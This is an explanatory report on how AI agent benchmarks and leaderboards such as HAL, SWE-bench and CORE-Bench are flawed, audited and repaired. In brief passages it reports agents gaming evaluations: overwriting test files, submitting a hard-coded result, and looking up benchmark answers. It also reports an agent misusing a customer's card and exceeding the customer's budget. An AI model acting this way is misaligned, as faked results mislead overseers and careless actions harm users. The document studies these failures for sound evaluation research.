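The first three published scores are higher than the best of the five reruns. The way LATS was tested explains most of its gap. Its developers left out four of the 164 problems without saying so, three because those problems lacked example tests and one because of an execution error. This added 2.3 points if LATS would have failed all four. They also checked some solutions against only part of the official tests, which added about 3 points in the reruns.

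The low baseline matters at least as much as the high scores. LDB's reported 89.6% is 14.6 points above the reported GPT-4 baseline of 75.0%, but the gain was only 1.4 points in the reruns. The newer GPT-4 version used in the reruns explains little of this difference, because the June 2023 version scored only about three points lower than the newer one.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute many of these discrepancies to poor standardization more than to carelessness. HumanEval's designers made it to test models, which don't need example tests. Agents that debug their own code do need them, but three problems had none, so each team handled those problems in its own way. Reflexion's developers dropped them, while LDB's wrote new tests. Leaderboard sites such as Papers With Code ranked agents and plain models together, even when their developers had tested them in different ways.

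WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row gets an error message. The limit affected 30 of STeP's 129 Reddit tasks. In one log, the agent correctly reported that it could not post, and WebArena's scoring software recorded a success. Kapoor and colleagues don't say how many of the 30 tasks were scored wrongly. If all 30 were false successes, correcting them would lower STeP's score on the Reddit tasks by about 23 percentage points but its overall score by less than 4, so it would probably have kept first place.

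Repeating runs would expose some of these problems, but agents are expensive to run. Five runs of LATS on HumanEval cost about $670, and a single run on SWE-bench can cost thousands of dollars. Few teams can afford five runs on SWE-bench, so most publish one run without error bars. LATS's scores differed by up to nine points across its five runs, so a developer who ran it only once could have reported a score well above or below its average.

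### Checklists and audits since 2025

Kapoor also helped create the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Its items cover whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, whether the scoring recognizes success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limitations. Two of the items, on managing rate limits and on stating clearly which capability the benchmark measures, draw on "AI Agents That Matter".

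Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100%.

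Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that tests computer use, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low on the Chrome section as a result. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark comes out. This seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' demand that web benchmarks test whether agents can cope with changing sites. Benchmark developers could satisfy both by preparing altered copies of a frozen site and keeping those copies secret.

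Some researchers now use the checklist when designing their own tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, describes a test in which the agent cannot access the held-out test set, a separate agent does the scoring, and the researchers report how much results vary between runs.

Audits have found especially serious problems in software benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark even if all the other tasks were sound. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from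 memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, a model may have guessed requirements that the task description left out.

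Software can now search for such errors on a much larger scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks that involved agents or tool use. These rates are approximate, because the tool found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, and some of its other reports may have been false alarms.

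These audits complicate Kapoor and colleagues' view that evaluation errors tend to inflate scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the ranking of models changed. Errors by agent developers may well tend to raise scores, since people look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them, but errors in the benchmarks themselves can raise or lower them.

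### The price of secrecy

Contamination strengthens the case for secret tests. OpenAI now calls for more privately written benchmarks and points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Regularly replacing the questions also limits leaks, but a new set may be easier or harder than the last, which makes scores difficult to compare over time.

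A more serious drawback is that outsiders cannot check a hidden test for errors. The reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro needed the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions, and OpenAI's estimate covers only the public tasks. The benchmark also includes tasks from private code repositories. If its developers built those tasks in the same way, a similar share may be broken, but outside engineers cannot check. Zhu and colleagues likewise assessed only open benchmarks in detail, which excluded FrontierMath.

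Benchmark developers can reduce this problem by giving independent auditors access to the secret tasks and publishing old tasks once they have replaced them. They can also run automated checks before release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that looks for wrong reference solutions and for instructions that are incomplete, contradictory or impossible to follow.

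## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of the inaccurate scores of 2024 arose because each team tested its own agent with its own code. In response, the Princeton group built shared testing software and ran other people's agents itself. It publishes the results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a site that lists the accuracy and cost of agents on nine benchmarks. Princeton University's *About HAL* presents the project as a response to the problems described in "AI Agents That Matter".

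### How HAL tests an agent

To test an agent on HAL, a developer supplies one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. For each task, HAL's software starts a separate machine or container, copies in the necessary files, enforces the time limit, collects the answer and passes it to the benchmark's scoring code. Because the agent's code is separate from the scoring code, developers can test one agent on several benchmarks without rewriting it.

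The software can run hundreds of virtual machines at once on Microsoft's cloud, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours. It also logs every call to a model, counts the tokens and calculates the cost. The team publishes the complete logs, but encrypts them so that automated scrapers can't copy the benchmark's questions.

In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues reported a study of 21,730 rollouts, each a complete attempt by an agent at one task. The study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Direct comparisons of these models had been rare, as earlier work had tested four or more of them with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. The study later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

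### What higher spending bought

The most expensive model run was on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is better on both cost and accuracy, in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven, but being on the frontier doesn't necessarily make a model a good choice. HAL starts the frontier at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose not to use an agent. The first agent on the curve is therefore the one that solves the most tasks per dollar, even if it solves very few. On HAL's current table for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark discussed below, one frontier agent solves 8.9% of the tasks for $2.05 in total.

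The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* shows an especially large cost gap between agents on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. An agent using OpenAI's o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111.11, while a simple agent using the smaller o4-mini got the same score for $1.74. As on HumanEval, the elaborate agent was not measurably more accurate than a cheap baseline.

On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to illustrate how much the scaffold matters, but the agents also use differently priced models, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Their comparison of specialised scaffolds with HAL's general-purpose one better isolates the scaffold's effect because it keeps the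 model the same. On CORE-Bench Hard and a set of software repair tasks, the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, and the specialised one was more accurate in 20 of 24.

The study also compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's claim that higher effort *reduced* accuracy in the majority of runs overstates this result, because the 21 cases include ties. Even if there were no ties, lower effort would win 21 or more of the 36 comparisons about one time in five if each were a coin toss. "High" effort was also fairly modest for Anthropic's models, at 4,096 reasoning tokens. The results show that paying for more reasoning often didn't improve accuracy, but they don't show that more reasoning is harmful.

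Agents can also look better or worse depending on whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the team measured cost in tokens, but in only one when they used dollars. It used tokens efficiently, but its input price was 12 times GPT-5's. Such price gaps can change quickly. The price of o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

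### What the logs revealed

HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, too many for people to read. The researchers analysed 2,184 of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour matching a written description. They checked samples of the flagged logs by hand and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many cases the tool missed.

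On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the tool found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer and carried on without it, and in another GPT-4.1 decided not to use it. These agents behaved better than the abstract's phrase "searching for the benchmark" suggests. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes a less innocent shortcut, in which DeepSeek V3 failed to process a file while reproducing a paper and then submitted a hard-coded value as the result.

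The most worrying mistakes occurred in TAU-bench (also written τ-bench), which simulates an airline's customer service. Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a booking with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the charge. In another log, it charged $2,010 to a simulated customer with a $1,000 budget. A benchmark that reports only accuracy scores these mistakes as zero, the same as declining to book.

The team later threw out all the scores from the scaffold that made these mistakes, an agent in TAU-bench's official code that shows the model some worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on testing it, the team found through log analysis that the examples included tasks from the test itself. The leak makes the scores meaningless, and the team can't tell from the logs how often agents would misuse a card under fair conditions. The mistakes still happened, though, and seeing test tasks in advance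 should, if anything, have made them less likely.

The team also found in the logs that some failures weren't entirely the agent's fault. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed attempts ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. The team could not afford to restore each attempt to the point of failure, fix the problem and continue, so it could not determine how many would otherwise have succeeded.

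### One scaffold for every model

In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce results from published papers using the papers' code and data. In November 2025 the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 45 tasks of the benchmark's hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold.

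Kapoor reported the team's checks on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table combines the results of these checks with costs from Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. All scores are from before the team corrected the grading, and the CORE-Agent figures for the two Sonnet models are for high reasoning effort.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
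|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412.42 | 42.2%, $331.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $100.48 | 46.7%, $65.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $92.34 | 62.2%, $68.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $168.99 | 77.8%, $87.16 |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run, and one task is worth 2.2 points, so some of the ranking could be due to chance, but the 16-task improvement for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be.

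The automatic grading had also rejected correct answers, for example because of tiny rounding differences. The team accepted the model's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online. With these corrections, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 42 of the remaining 44 tasks (95%), and the team declared the benchmark solved.

HAL used the same scaffold for every model so that differences in score would reflect the models. This works only if the scaffold suits all the models about equally well. Kapoor acknowledged that this might no longer be true. He suggested that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones.

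Later results count against the second explanation as a general rule. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark and tested newer models on the resulting 39 tasks. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them and GPT-5.4 solved only 51%. With OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 solved 95%. Anyone who compared the two models using only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4.

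Two behaviors in the logs may explain this. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 used a vision model to read answers off figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, and this often failed when the agent used it as a last resort. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon a paper's code and write their own. Across all the scaffolds, such rewrites succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for targeted fixes to the original code.

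On the repaired benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code. This difference of three tasks was much smaller than the gap between the scaffolds on the original benchmark. The tasks, grading and some run settings had changed, so flaws in the original test may have caused part of the earlier gap.

The episode also shows how much a frontier depends on which agents have been tested. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page, which covers only HAL's own scaffolds, doesn't list the model on any frontier, but the university's *Claude Code* page lists it on the CORE-Bench frontier. Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, which cost $412, was on that frontier in the October study but has since dropped off. An untested combination of model and scaffold could likewise displace any agent now on it.

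### The private test set

Kapoor also promised to open a private test set. The group had prepared the set from different papers when creating CORE-Bench and planned to use it once an agent passed 80%. This set almost certainly became CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), which Nadgir and colleagues developed from 30 tasks written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard. After removing faulty tasks and adding six new ones, they had 19, mostly from engineering and physics, fields the original benchmark did not cover.

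Twelve agents using Codex CLI scored between 84% and 100%. This is good evidence that success on CORE-Bench carries over to other fields, although the scores may be slightly too high. The researchers removed the last five tasks after looking for errors among those that agents had failed, and removing failed tasks tends to raise scores. They also published their data and logs, so the tasks can presumably no longer serve as a secret test.

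The same review found problems in 31 of the 45 original tasks. Fifteen contained errors, 20 had shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing the paper, and four of these had both. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. The December announcement had mentioned only nine faulty tasks. Agents still scored close to perfect on the repaired version, which supports the claim that they had solved the benchmark. However, the original 95% was weaker evidence for that claim than it seemed.

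Cost still distinguished the best agents once their accuracy scores had converged. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4% on the repaired benchmark, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

### HAL's limits

Of the 49 entries on HAL's CORE-Bench table, 47 are based on a single run. One of the two exceptions, an agent using DeepSeek R1, cost about $35 in one run and $128 in the other. Small differences can also determine which agents are on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code is just off it because it solves 62.2% of tasks, while a mixture of two other agents would solve 63.2% at the same cost, a difference of less than half a task.

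HAL's published costs ignore caching discounts. This overstates costs most for scaffolds that reuse a lot of cached context, and could rank agents in the wrong order by cost. In the tests on the repaired CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent used no caching, while some Codex CLI agents used it heavily.

The leaderboard doesn't report latency, the time an agent takes to finish, because running hundreds of tasks at once causes delays that an ordinary user wouldn't face, and running them one after another would take weeks. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so tests before and after the switch measured different models. HAL also depends on companies whose products it ranks, since OpenAI and Google provide credits for running their models.

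According to HAL's front page in November 2026, the team had paused adding new models to concentrate on reliability. The newest models on the CORE-Bench table date from November 2025, so the table is little help in choosing between current models.

### Measuring reliability

An agent with 80% accuracy might solve the same four-fifths of tasks every time, or it might solve every task four times out of five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the conference ICML, propose measuring such differences along four dimensions:

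- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 26 TAU-bench tasks that had passed a check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random.

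For each task, the consistency of the outcome is

(2p − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures give 1, and four successes out of five give 0.36. A mistake in the first version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Four outside readers noticed it, and the team corrected it in the final version.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The latest update to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* adds models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

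How slow this progress looks depends partly on the scale. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately. Every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. In their post about the study, also titled *New paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They calculate that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

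They also consider the objection that reliability won't matter once accuracy is high enough. They reply that high-stakes unsupervised work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which they doubt current kinds of agents will reach. The consistency formula gives the objection some support. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot have an average outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0.96 at 99%. Very accurate agents must therefore be consistent in whether they succeed, though their rare failures could still be unpredictable or do serious harm.

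While preparing the final version, the team checked HAL's general-purpose scaffold and found three ways for an agent to find GAIA's answers. A file in a folder the agent could access contained both the question and the correct answer. The file paths of attachments included the benchmark's name. Agents could also visit websites with copies of the answers, and the team found many cases where they did. The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host GAIA.

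The top three GAIA results on HAL's front page, with scores of up to 74.5%, use the same scaffold, so those older results may be inflated. The check also showed that a missing software component had lowered the agent's scores by making it fail every task with an Excel file.

### Outside use and newer projects

HAL is the official leaderboard for CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis tasks. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, HAL has also accepted the center's ReplicatorBench, though HAL's front page still listed only the original nine benchmarks in November 2026. The most consequential outside criticisms have been corrections, especially Carlini's, which changed the CORE-Bench results and the team's view of scaffolds.

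The group has since begun to study how much agents help people. In an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and sometimes without AI. They took about 2.1 times as long without AI. The true difference may be larger, because 5 of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit. However, the participants had also written the study and knew when they had help, which may have biased the result.

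Another project moves away from fixed benchmarks. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overestimate and underestimate progress, partly because benchmark tasks must be precisely specified. They plan experiments in a range of real-world domains to get early warning of new capabilities.
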